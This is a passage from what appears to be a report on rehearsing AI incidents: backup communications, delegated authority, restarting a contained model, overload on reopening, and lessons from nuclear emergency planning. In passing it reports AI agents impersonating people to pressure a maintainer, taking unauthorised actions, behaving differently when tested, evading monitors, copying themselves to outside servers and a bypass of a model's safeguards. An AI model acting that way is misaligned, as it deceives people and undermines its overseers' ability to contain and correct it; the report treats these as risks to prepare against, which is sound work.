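Suppose a company has three channels, each unavailable 5% of the time. If they fail independently, the probability that all three are down at a given moment is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

This is about 0.01%, or roughly an hour a year. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a broken login service. That cause is present 0.5% of the time, and each channel is down for reasons of its own another 4.5% of the time. The probability of losing all three becomes approximately

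0.005 + 0.045³ ≈ 0.0051

All three channels would then be down at once about 0.5% of the time, or 45 hours a year, which is about 40 times the earlier figure. Adding a fourth channel with the same weakness would leave the figure at about 0.5%. Keeping three channels but reducing the shared portion of failures from a tenth to a hundredth would lower it to about 0.06%. A company therefore gains far more by removing a shared dependency than by adding another channel that has it.

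Even the higher figure is an average over the whole year, whereas responders need their channels during an incident. At Rogers, the incident was the shared cause, so the company's phones and internet connections failed when staff needed them. The task force that reviewed Fukushima was reassured by the diversity of nuclear operators' channels. Diversity is a better reason for confidence than the number of channels, provided that someone has checked what the channels have in common.

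Organisers can check whether channels could fail together by listing what each one needs to work: electricity, a network operator, a login, an address book and perhaps an administrator to add new members. Microsoft's email and its chat and meeting service, Teams, can fail together. In November 2026, Outlook, Exchange Online and parts of Teams and Copilot stopped working for many users at once, according to The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, ‘code orange’ issued*. A company that kept email as its backup for Teams could have lost both, along with Copilot, the AI assistant its staff might have asked for help.

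### What is different about AI incidents

In many AI incidents, responders may cut off their own communications when they contain the problem. The provider with the leaking model does this when it shuts down the model that its chat and paging depend on. Staff who search logs by asking a coding assistant also lose much of their view of the system, even though the logs still exist.

Meta had a similar problem with conventional software when it first tested shutting down a whole region. According to @Scale's *The Evolution of Disaster Recovery at Meta* (2023), the program managing the shutdown shut down in response to the same signal before it had finished switching off the other services. Meta later let its control services ignore power-related shutdown signals. An AI provider might similarly protect its paging by running it on fixed rules, or on another company's model with separate hosting.

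An agent can also take part in the responders' channel. If it has permission to read staff email, it can read the invitation to the emergency chat, and if it can send messages, it can impersonate a colleague. One agent in the UK AI Security Institute's tests used false identities to put pressure on a software maintainer, so an inject about false messages need not involve a human intruder. It is easy to check what a particular agent can access, but much harder to predict whether it would interfere with its own containment. Players should have to establish what it can read before they discuss how to stop it.

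Voices and writing styles are now easy to imitate, so a scenario might include a call from someone who sounds exactly like the chief executive and orders the team to restart the model. Moving to an encrypted app does not solve this, because encryption protects messages in transit but does not establish who belongs in the conversation. The US National Security Agency warned its staff in February 2025 that Russian hackers were using phishing to get into conversations on the encrypted app Signal, according to CBS News' *NSA warned of vulnerabilities in Signal app* (2025). Signal pointed out that phishing is not a flaw in its encryption. In March 2025, senior US officials discussed military strikes in a Signal group to which someone had accidentally added a journalist.

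### What the exercise should test

People who lose contact with their managers need to know what they may do alone. A usable rule specifies the person, the trigger, the permitted action and its limits. For example, if neither the duty director nor her deputy answers within ten minutes, the duty engineer may stop the model for all customers but may not delete its weights or logs. Once contact returns, the engineer reports what he has done and the director takes over.

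CISA's *Communicating Under Pressure* (2026), written with the FBI and agencies in four other countries, advises service providers to name primary and alternate contacts and to set approval paths and escalation criteria before a crisis. Escalation criteria are the weak point for AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. An engineer authorized to act in an emergency may hesitate if nobody has defined what counts as one.

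Delegation has its own risks. A junior employee may shut down a hospital's triage tool over a false alarm, or an impostor may persuade her to. Requiring two people to agree reduces both risks, but nobody can act if one of them is unreachable. A reasonable compromise is to let one person take steps that are easy to reverse and require two for the rest. Evaluators should judge players' decisions by what they knew at the time, since players who expect to be blamed for acting alone will learn to wait.

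Organisers can test for conflicting actions by splitting the players into two groups that cannot reach each other. If both groups have authority to act, one may restart a system just as the other isolates it.

Players might check a caller's identity by calling back on a printed number or asking for a code word that the company distributes only on paper. Controllers should make at least one genuine call as well as a false one, because a team that guards against impostors by rejecting every instruction may also ignore the real director.

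After a series of attacks on British companies in 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised firms to store response plans offline and to plan for phone trees, in which each person calls several others (Digital Watch, *UK government urges firms to keep paper backups for cyberattack recovery*, 2025). A printed contact list is easy to test by calling twenty of the numbers and counting how many reach the right person. The list should include customers, suppliers and regulators, so that the team doesn't have to write to a public mailbox, as OpenAI did with Services Australia.

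A fallback meeting point needs a time as well as a place. Staff might go to a particular office if chat has been down for half an hour, while remote workers dial into an independent conference line on the hour. During the exercise, someone should check that the office door opens without the company network and that the conference line doesn't require a company login.

Some decisions cannot wait for outsiders either. Gekker and colleagues call for exercises that test coordination between AI providers and the organisations deploying their models, and an organiser could cut the link between the two. The hospital's players would then have to decide whether to keep using the triage tool, while the provider's players decided what to publish without knowing what the hospital had seen. CISA advises providers to state what they know and do not know, and to timestamp each update even when there is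 no news.

For infrastructure operators, the isolation may last much longer. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that CISA launched a planning initiative called CI Fortify in May 2026. It assumes that an operator cannot trust its telecommunications, internet, vendors or upstream providers, and that intruders are already inside its control network. Under the initiative, operators should be able to run safely while isolated for weeks to months. POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* (2026) adds that they may need to contact a licensing server before they can restore some systems. The CI Fortify scenario is too severe for most AI companies, but a water utility that uses a hosted model should find out whether it can manage for a month without the model.

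### Announcing the loss or removing the tools

In a tabletop exercise, the facilitator announces that communications have failed. A consultant quoted by Security Magazine does this early in his exercises, taking away email, Teams and the public status page, and finds that most organisations "completely fall apart". He gives no figures, and consultants have an interest in finding problems, but the result is plausible. It also suggests that an announcement alone can expose a missing plan with almost no effort.

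A tabletop exercise simulates lost communications poorly when the players sit in the same room, because they carry on talking after they hear that all channels are down. An organiser can put them in separate rooms and have a controller carry written notes between them, with a ten-minute delay. The players then notice the loss, and the exercise still doesn't touch any real system. But if a player says she would use the satellite phone, the controller has to guess whether it would work.

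In a functional exercise, the organisers withdraw the usual communication tools, and a responder has to phone colleagues on the backup phone. She may find that the battery is flat, the subscription has lapsed or nobody at the other end has switched their phone on. Evaluators can time how long it takes to reach half the team, count the people nobody reaches, and note whether anyone makes decisions in the meantime. This kind of test might well have revealed Rogers' shortage of SIM cards.

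Organisations can start with a smaller exercise. MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing* reports that a CISA specialist, speaking at an agency event in September, suggested testing whether employees can communicate by backup methods. He also warned that short, isolated tests can give a false impression until an organisation tries its whole system. For example, a fifteen-minute call-round can check whether the phone numbers work, but not whether forty people can coordinate a shutdown by phone for six hours.

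### Whether total loss is too rare to rehearse

A company's staff can lose their communications in an otherwise ordinary week, even when other companies' networks are working. Rogers' staff were cut off while competitors' networks were running normally, because they had too few ways to use those networks. Managers may object that a complete loss of communications is too unlikely to justify a day of their staff's time. For most software companies, that objection is fair only if the exercise assumes that no phone, radio or network works anywhere.

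Partial losses of communications are more common than total ones, and rehearsing one can prepare people for several causes. Days after the Microsoft failure in November 2026, the NSA's classified internal network went down. *From FAA Flight Halts to NSA Net* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that officials told CNN other secure systems could still carry urgent intelligence to the president, though this assurance did not cover everything the network normally does. Exercises should therefore leave players one slow or limited channel and make them choose what to send over it.

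Companies can also match the effort they put into rehearsing each communications failure to how likely it is. A company might hold a call-round every few months, remove its main chat from one exercise a year, and discuss a total blackout only in a tabletop. An AI provider has reason to rehearse losing its chat more often if shutting down its own model would also take down the chat.

### Protecting real operations

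Taking away responders' real tools for an exercise, such as by cutting a network link, can cause a real incident. Facebook's outage began when a safeguard failed during routine maintenance. The NSA's network went down during a software update, after which some systems did not restart as expected.

It is safer to take tools away from the players than to disable the systems themselves. Organisers can ask players to close their chat and email, or suspend those accounts for two hours, while a separate duty team keeps full access and handles any real incident. Controllers need their own channel and a phrase that stops the exercise immediately. They should test how to restore access before they withdraw it. Players should begin every call to an outsider by saying that it is an exercise, because a convincing warning about leaked passwords could otherwise set off a real response at a hospital.

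Testing whether engineers can reach failed equipment may require a real shutdown, which organisations could build up to gradually, as Meta did. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes tests in which the company cuts power to an entire data-centre region without protective steps beforehand. Engineers first checked individual problems in regions not yet in service and in replicas of live ones, then moved to the newest and smallest live regions, and finally to large ones. They decided in advance which harms were acceptable, such as brief service errors, and which were not, such as permanent data loss or lasting effects beyond the region.

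Preparing for these tests also made Meta look for circular dependencies, in which two services each need the other to start. The company now checks for them continuously and keeps a recovery kit that can start the control software if the checks miss one. Neither of Meta's later accounts describes a test that disconnects the whole backbone. Few organisations have spare regions to practise on, but a smaller AI provider could start by blocking its engineers' normal access to an isolated copy of one system and seeing whether they can still get in.

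Emergency access can weaken security at other times. Facebook acknowledged that its defences against intruders had slowed its repair of an outage, but considered the stronger everyday security worth the delay because such outages should be rare. Organisers should therefore close any temporary accounts and chat groups when the exercise ends, before an intruder finds them.

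## Recovery, reentry and the return to normal service

After containment, someone has to decide whether to restore the system, in what form and for whom. These decisions can take days or weeks, and a wrong one can restart the incident. Nuclear planners have separate names for the stages of this period, whereas most AI guidance calls all of it recovery.

### The nuclear terms and their AI counterparts

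American nuclear emergency plans follow NUREG-0654, a joint NRC and FEMA document that turns the sixteen planning standards into detailed criteria. Under the recovery and reentry standard, a plan must describe how officials will decide to relax protective measures, for example by letting people back into an evacuated area. FEMA's manual for its radiological preparedness programme defines recovery and reentry.

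Reentry is a temporary, controlled visit to the restricted zone. For example, a farmer might go in for two hours to feed livestock, carrying a device that records her radiation dose. In a return, evacuated residents move back permanently into areas that officials have cleared for unrestricted use. Recovery is the longer process of reducing radiation and contamination until the public can live in an area without restrictions.

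State and local officials make these decisions for the area outside the plant. Under FEMA's draft *REP Planning Guidance* (2002), each organisation identifies by title the person in charge of its response. At state level this is typically the governor, though the director of emergency management usually does the work. The plant's operator names the people who will run recovery on site.

Officials assess reentry by multiplying the dose rate in the zone by the length of the visit, and return by estimating the dose residents would receive over a year. The US Environmental Protection Agency recommends relocating people who would receive 20 millisieverts or more in the first year if they stayed, or 5 in any later year, so estimated doses have to be below those levels before residents go back.

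| Nuclear stage | What officials measure | Counterpart for an AI system | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reentry | Dose rate and length of stay | Supervised access: named investigators examine the contained model with no outside connection | Whether the isolation holds and the logs are complete |
| Return | Projected dose over a year | Staged return of users, beginning with a small group | Test results, then the behaviour of the model with each group |
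| Recovery | Contamination of ground, food and water | Full restoration, with normal access and routine monitoring | A period at full traffic without a repeat |

The parallel is weakest on measurement. Two teams with working radiation meters will get much the same reading, but operators have no instrument that shows whether a model will leak passwords again, so they have to infer it from tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 8% of runs, roughly the rate at which the UK AI Security Institute's agents took unauthorised action in July. Ten test runs would all be clean about 43% of the time. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 36 runs, or about 3,000 if the fault appears once in a thousand runs. The tests also have to resemble real use, and the model must not behave differently when it recognises a test.

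After a reactor accident, officials can sometimes wait for the radiation to fade. Iodine-131, a major early hazard, has a half-life of eight days. A contained AI model stays just as dangerous in storage. But unlike officials restoring a contaminated town, an AI operator can give investigators a copy of the model to examine or go back to an earlier version.

### From containment to restart

In the earlier example, an AI provider's model sent customers' passwords to an outside server. The model is now off, and a hospital that used it is ranking patients by hand and wants to know when the model will be back.

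The provider first has to weigh preserving evidence against rebuilding quickly. The Center for Internet Security (CIS, 2025) warns that organisations which reset compromised machines and move on, without learning how far an incident went, will keep having the same problem. The evidence to keep includes intermediate versions of the weights and time-stamped logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, according to the October 2026 key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA. The provider can do both by copying everything first and rebuilding on other machines, but this requires more hardware and leaves another copy of the weights to guard. Players should have to say how long the hospital can wait for the copying to finish.

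They then need a version they know to be good. The agencies tell operators to rebuild from verified baselines, which National Law Review lists as model weights, the surrounding software's code, container images (packaged copies of a program with everything it needs to run) and tool settings. Each may have gone wrong on a different date. If the leak began ten weeks ago, last week's backup probably contains the fault. If the cause was poisoned training data, even last year's weights may be unsafe. An organiser can offer players a recent backup made after the leak began and an older one that lacks an important security fix, so that both choices carry a risk.

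An incident during training is harder to undo because continuing the run can train the bad behaviour into the model. The agencies call for "training-safe recovery", meaning procedures that neither reinforce the patterns behind the incident nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, if trainers penalise a model only when a monitor detects misbehaviour, the model may learn to evade the monitor.

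Responders should disable exposed credentials at once but may need to delay issuing replacements, because new passwords will also leak if the model or an attacker can still read the password store. The practices therefore combine withdrawing credentials with closing any route back in, such as a backdoor in the code or a hidden communication channel. TechRadar's contributor from Mitiga objects that the agencies' list of things to monitor leaves out identities and access tokens, which a deployed agent uses to act. He sells security services, but his objection is fair, because a customer who connected the model to her calendar may have given it a token that keeps working after she changes her password.

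Before a restart, operators must confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and the shutdown mechanism all work. They should also verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's recorded actions. The replay should give the same result each time, but it tests only the controls, so a successful replay does not show that the model is safe. Testing whether the model would misbehave again takes many fresh runs. ExecutiveGov reports that participants at NIST's May workshop described AI incidents as difficult to reproduce, because a system may produce different outputs under similar conditions.

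The agencies also advise investigators who use AI to verify key facts with people and with models from outside the family involved in the incident. Investigators should assume, the agencies add, that a monitored model's output may contain something designed to defeat the monitor, a problem that radiation does not pose.

Someone then has to sign off on the restart. The Vanguard USA reports that organisations should resume training, evaluation or deployment only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. The operator must also document the decision and the remaining risk it has accepted. "Senior leadership" is too vague for an exercise. FEMA's draft guidance includes a more practical sample county plan, in which the first commissioner the dispatcher reaches takes charge and the sheriff fills in until then. The AI provider could likewise name a signatory and a deputy, preferably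 people who aren't responsible for the model's revenue. Evaluators will learn a lot from how the signatory handles a one-page restart form with the line for remaining risk left blank.

Customers need to know which passwords leaked, between which dates, and what to do before they reconnect. The agencies also want operators to notify outsiders whose systems an agent passed through to reach something else, and to share timelines and transcripts with their responders. If the restored model is an older version or refuses more requests, customers need to know before their own software stops working.

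Before restarting, players should decide what would trigger a second shutdown, because afterwards they will have promised customers that the problem is over. They might agree to stop the leaking model immediately, without a meeting, if it connects to an unapproved server, but to move it back only one stage if odd answers increase. A first stage without incident is weak evidence that the fault is gone. If the fault appears once in 100,000 requests and the first group of users sends 10,000, the chance of seeing it is about 10%. The triggers therefore have to stay in force after all users have returned.

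### Why a restored service can fail again

A service can also collapse on reopening when nothing is wrong with the model. Suppose it can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally gets 700. A network fault blocks every reply for a minute. Customers' software tries each failed request twice more, so the number of attempts rises to

700 × 3 = 2,100 a second

Engineers fix the network, but the outage continues because the load is now more than twice what the servers can handle. Requests wait so long that customers' software gives up and tries again before the answer arrives. The servers are fully occupied answering abandoned requests, so every attempt still fails and the retries keep the load at 2,100.

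To end it, engineers must admit so few new requests that the servers could cope even if customers tried each one three times. If they admit x requests a second, they need

3x < 1,000

so x must be below about 333. That is a third of capacity and less than half of normal traffic. They also have a queue to deal with. Ten minutes of overload can leave 660,000 requests waiting. If engineers admit 200 new requests a second, which become 600 attempts, the servers have room to clear 400 old ones a second, and the queue takes about 27 minutes to empty. Deleting the queue is faster but loses whatever customers sent. Once answers arrive in time, the retries stop and engineers can raise traffic in steps. Turning off retries would work without turning anyone away, but those settings are often in customers' software, out of the engineers' reach.

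The example assumes that servers keep working on requests whose senders have given up. If the servers discarded those requests and answered newer ones first, enough replies would arrive in time for the service to recover by itself.

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues called this pattern a metastable failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A trigger pushes a system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone. They argue that the loop is the root cause, since many triggers can start it. They also describe a vulnerable state, in which a system works normally but a large enough trigger would push it into the bad state. The service above is vulnerable at any load over 333 requests a second, although its dashboards look fine at 700.

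*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed public incident reports and found that at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade fitted the pattern of a metastable failure. In the cases it collected, retries were the most common feedback loop, and engineers most often recovered by cutting load. Companies choose which incidents to publish and how much to explain, so the true share could be higher or lower. The server backlog in the October 2025 Amazon outage looks like a later example.

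AI services may be particularly prone to overload when they restart after a long shutdown, because agents can resume many interrupted tasks at once and a single task can generate hundreds of requests. This surge makes a good inject for the morning of the restart. Alarms go off, customers report failures, and players have to work out whether the model is misbehaving again or the service is just overloaded. If they mistake overload for misbehavior and shut the service down again, the backlog grows.

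### Repairing machines by hand

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software on Windows computers. The software loads early when a computer starts, so the machines crashed, restarted and crashed again. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that could not finish starting did not reliably receive the correction. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices.

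CrowdStrike contained the fault in little more than an hour, but repairing the affected Windows machines took ten days. On many of them, someone had to start the machine in a restricted mode and delete one file. If the disk was encrypted, that person first had to enter a 48-digit recovery key, and some companies had stored the keys on servers that were also down. CrowdStrike reported on 25 July that more than 97% of its Windows installations were running again, and put the figure at about 99% on 29 July.

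Organisers can use arithmetic to make that delay concrete. If a company has 5,000 dead laptops and each takes a technician fifteen minutes to fix, the repairs require 1,250 hours of work, or nearly eight working days for a team of 20. Players have to choose which 200 machines to fix first. The order matters because some systems have their own backlog. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because a crew-tracking tool could not keep up with the accumulated changes, while other US airlines recovered sooner.

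A provider can restore a hosted model centrally, so most AI incidents will not require technicians to repair machines one by one. But the same problem of scale arises when copies of a model run on customers' own machines, or when each customer has to do part of the repair. In the password leak, thousands of customers may have to change credentials and search their own logs. The provider cannot do this for them and can only find out how many have finished.

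### Waiting for an outside authority

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that Anthropic said it had about 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models kept running.

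The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work and that several less capable models could also do it. The company is defending its own product, but its complaint that the order gave no specific details of the security concern matters for recovery, because a company cannot easily prove it has fixed a problem nobody has fully described.

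Service came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, first on its own platforms and later through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it returned first because only a few trusted organisations used it. An operator planning a staged return can begin with the users it knows best.

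Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic, which trained it, says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Researchers at the Commerce Department tested the safeguards before and after the change. The new classifier also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Those requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and within days some users were complaining that the model had got worse. Until 7 July, subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. That limit would have reduced any rush on the first day, whether or not that was its purpose.

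The government's standard remained vague. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That condition is broader than fixing one bypass.

There is little evidence of what customers did during the 19 days, but most presumably went back to whichever model they had used the week before. According to Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, the immediate impact was limited because the models had been on sale for only three days. Andreas Prins of the software company SUSE agreed in Xataka's *Andreas Prins, experto en soberanía digital* and added that the damage would have been far greater three to five months later, once companies ran customer service and decision-making on the models. SUSE sells alternatives to the big American providers,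 so his admission that little went wrong is more persuasive than his warning. NDTV describes a shock to thousands of businesses, but the executive it quotes speaks in general terms about processes that could fail.

Stan (2026) reports in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that by 15 June about 100 cybersecurity leaders had called for an end to the ban, arguing that it disarmed defenders. Few businesses seem to have changed suppliers on principle. Analysts in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* said that most European businesses were still putting performance ahead of independence from American technology.

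Gartner advises companies to decide task by task which work can use a substitute model, which should pause, and which should go back to people, rather than accept a vendor's automatic switch to another model. Applying this advice would be a useful test for players representing a customer. A customer that has never ranked its uses of a model will have to do so during the outage.

When players represent the provider, the simulation cell can include an official who has ordered the shutdown and will not say what would satisfy her. The players have to propose a test and persuade her to accept it. Anthropic has since suggested scoring each bypass on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The company would probably have scored the Amazon bypass low, so regulators may want their own scale. Players could still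 use those criteria to agree with the official in advance on what would justify switching the model off again.

### Making exercises reach recovery

Most exercises end before recovery begins. Players in CISA's 2024 scenario were asked about returning a model to service but did not have to do it, and the National Academies' *Response to and Recovery from Nuclear Incidents* (2024) found the same gap in radiological exercises. The obvious reason is that two hours barely cover the first day of an incident. Senior players tend to leave once they have ordered the shutdown, although one of them will have to sign off on the restart. Recovery also lacks a dramatic decision to build up to, since much of it is comparing files and waiting for test results.

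Recovery is also harder to write into an exercise. A facilitator can announce a leak in one sentence, but players deciding on a restart need backups, logs and test results that are consistent with each other. The National Academies' committee says that planners for a nuclear attack have concentrated on the first minutes and are only now extending their work to 72 hours. No one has systematically examined how responsibilities should change between response and recovery, so an organiser who wants to rehearse that handover may have no plan to test it against.

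One remedy is to start the exercise on day 10. Players of the password-leak scenario would receive two pages of history and a folder containing 40 clean test runs, logs with a six-hour gap, the two imperfect backups and a letter in which the hospital asks for a restart date. They would have an hour to fill in the restart form. The facilitator would then reopen the service, and the overload would begin.

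The drawback is that players inherit decisions they did not make. If someone erased a server on day 2 of the invented history, players can blame that person and learn little about their own habits. The organisers also have to invent ten days of events, and each detail limits what players can do.

A separate recovery session avoids this if it takes place a week or two after an ordinary exercise and uses the players' own record of that exercise. Players who rebuilt the servers before copying the logs, for example, must make the restart decision without them. Between the sessions, engineers can restore a copy of the model from backup on isolated machines and time the work, so that players plan with a measured restore time. The drawback is that busy people must find a second date, and some will send a deputy who missed the first session.

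A company that has never rehearsed a shutdown should probably do so before it rehearses a restart, because recovery is slower than containment. Nobody can look up a procedure in the first ten minutes of a leak, whereas an organisation with ten days to recover can telephone experts, read its contracts and hold meetings. The slower pace is a weaker reason to put off testing backups, since more time for discussion won't fix a backup that doesn't work. Some of the choices that determine recovery also have to be made in the first hour, such as whether to copy the logs before wiping the machine.

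## Whether lessons from hazardous industries carry over to software

Much of the case for rehearsing long blackouts, lost communications and recovery comes from a nuclear accident. A software company may reasonably ask why it should copy the operators of reactors. The argument that it should rests on three premises:

1. AI services, like hazardous plants, are complex and tightly coupled, so small faults can combine into accidents that nobody foresaw.
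2. Severe accidents are too rare for an organisation to learn from experience alone how to respond.
3. Rehearsal exposes gaps that written plans hide.

If all three premises hold, AI developers should adopt similar exercises. The third premise has the best support. The first is true of only some AI services, and it comes from a theorist who was pessimistic about what preparation can achieve.

### Normal accidents

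The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the first premise in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the Three Mile Island accident. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a control-room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Each of these problems was manageable by itself.

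Perrow sorted systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot immediately see. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, steps have to follow a fixed order, and there is little slack. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department can usually wait. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow called their accidents "normal" because he thought the design made them inevitable, however rare.

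AI services are complex in this sense, and the conventional software beneath them can be too. In October 2025, for example, redundant copies of an Amazon program interfered with each other. Coupling varies much more. A model that summarises old contracts can stop for a day without much harm, but an agent that pays invoices may finish before anyone objects. Software also has some slack that a reactor lacks, because a hosted model does nothing once its servers stop, whereas a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. The premise therefore holds best for systems that act without review or that people cannot do without for an hour.

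Perrow's theory does not fit the conclusion well, though. If the worst accidents come from interactions that nobody foresaw, exercises that rehearse foreseen ones will miss them. He also thought that complexity and tight coupling make opposite demands on management. People facing a complex failure need freedom to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling calls for central instructions that everyone follows at once. He doubted that any organisation could do both, and concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

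Researchers on high-reliability organisations, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where constant training and a habit of deferring to whoever knows most seemed to keep accidents rare. The argument for transfer combines Perrow's explanation of why accidents happen with his opponents' methods for preventing them. It can still be coherent if exercises build general abilities, such as reaching people and settling who may act, which help in accidents nobody predicted. But a carrier's crew practises every working day at sea, so an AI team that holds a tabletop exercise twice a year should not expect the same benefit.

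### What AI researchers have borrowed

The second premise needs a qualification, because minor AI incidents are common. A company can learn a good deal about detection and notification from the control incidents that developers have disclosed since July 2026, but not about a catastrophe. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds that older industries built trust and common procedures over decades of practice. Mengesha thinks AI developers cannot rely on learning by doing, because the potential harm is growing while the time to respond is shrinking.

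Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, argues that the rules for reporting and investigating incidents in nuclear power, aviation and the life sciences are promising templates for AI because AI could also do great harm. He cites a 1975 NRC study whose worst case was 3,000 deaths soon after a reactor accident, and an estimate that a pathogen escaping from a laboratory could kill tens of millions. He argues that AI might also kill thousands within months.

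This is a good reason to take preparation seriously, but it gives little guidance on how to prepare. A plane crash and an epidemic can kill the same number of people yet require completely different responses. Ortega's proposal also supports exercises only indirectly, because it concerns reporting, containment and investigation.

One part of it would nevertheless help a scenario writer. Before release, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that its model poses no unacceptable risk of that kind. An incident would then be any event that weakens a claim in the case, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. Suppose the developer has claimed that its model cannot help a non-specialist find and exploit software flaws. An inject could report that a student has just done so, and the players could check the report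 against the written claim. However, the definition is narrow, and a leak of customers' passwords might not weaken any claim in the case.

Mengesha looks at what older systems of preparedness do rather than how much harm they guard against. The International Health Regulations require countries to pass on warnings within set times. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for classifying nuclear events, so that officials do not have to argue about terms during a crisis. US agencies responsible for particular sectors bring operators together through permanent channels. In each case, somebody has decided beforehand who must notify whom and where they will meet. Comparing what the systems do is a stronger basis for applying their lessons to AI, since confusion about whom to call looks much the same in a hospital, a power station and an AI company.

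He also acknowledges that the comparison fails in places, because AI harms often lack clear boundaries. A nuclear-style severity scale would be hard to apply to a cyberattack that disables safety controls in a biology laboratory, for example, or to a model that copies itself to an outside server and then does nothing further.

Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file what they would do, at what threshold and with what resources. Reviewers would look for gaps and conflicts, such as a developer's plan that depends on a cloud provider taking a step the provider's own plan omits. He expects companies to underinvest in preparation because each pays the full cost of its own while everyone shares the benefits. He suggests rewarding good filings with easier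 access to public computing resources or government contracts, and making firms forfeit a bond if they fail to act on a declared trigger.

A filed plan is still a written plan, so the third premise also applies to it. Mengesha acknowledges that companies might file responses they cannot carry out, and he includes regular tabletop exercises even in the smallest version of the registry. A tabletop exercise would catch plans that contradict each other, but it would not show that a developer can stop its model within the ten minutes stated in its filing.

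Other borrowings from hazardous industries lean towards prevention. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended regular emergency drills for the US government and inspectors inside AI companies, like those the NRC stations at nuclear plants. China has gone further in formally treating AI as a source of disaster. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and a standards committee has since applied to generative AI the country's four disaster phases, the last of which is recovery and reconstruction. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the first two phases, prevention and monitoring, and likens this to putting fire-resistant building codes ahead of fire escapes.

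### Where reactors and AI systems differ

Differences between reactors and AI systems matter only if they affect something an exercise tests. These differences depend on whether a provider hosts the model or has released its weights.

| | Nuclear plant | Hosted AI model | Model with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | One site | Data centres that the provider owns or rents | Any suitable computer with a copy |
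| Who can stop it | The operator | The provider | Each user, for that user's copy |
| How often it changes | Slowly, after review | As often as weekly | Whenever a user modifies a copy |
| Accident sequences | Engineers have analysed them for decades | A short, uneven record | A shorter one, since nobody sees every copy |
| Who can demand exercises | The NRC | Mainly customers, through contracts | Nobody, for most copies |

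A nuclear plant's emergency staff know where the reactor is and who lives nearby. An AI provider may not know that a hospital's triage tool depends on its model, because the hospital bought the tool from another company. Nuclear exercises can still be adapted for AI if planners replace the ten-mile zone around the plant with the provider's map of dependencies, and have people play customers instead of the county sheriff.

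Some lessons from hazardous industries do not carry over to models with open weights. A developer cannot practise recalling a model that thousands of people have downloaded, because no such procedure exists. Wasil and colleagues warn that the theft of a powerful model's weights would undermine the government's response in the same way. Pandemic planning is a better guide here than nuclear planning. Health officials cannot withdraw a virus, so they track its spread, warn those most at risk and reduce their exposure. Exercise participants facing a dangerous open model could likewise practise finding misuse, repairing the software it attacks and persuading hosting sites to remove copies.

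**Weekly updates.** A stable plant can rely on an exercise result for years, but a software team cannot. Suppose each weekly release has a 2% chance of breaking a given step in the response plan, for instance by renaming the tool that revokes credentials. The chance that the step still works after 13 weeks is

0.98¹³ ≈ 0.77

Suppose each technical step in a response plan has a 2% chance of breaking each week. The chance that a given step still works after a year is about 35%. If the plan has ten such steps and they break independently, the chance that all ten still work after 13 weeks is only 7%. The 2% is invented, but even a much smaller figure would make the nuclear industry's eight-year cycle useless for technical steps. Decisions about authority go out of date more slowly. A company might therefore check its technical steps automatically with every release, and bring people together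 less often to practise decisions.

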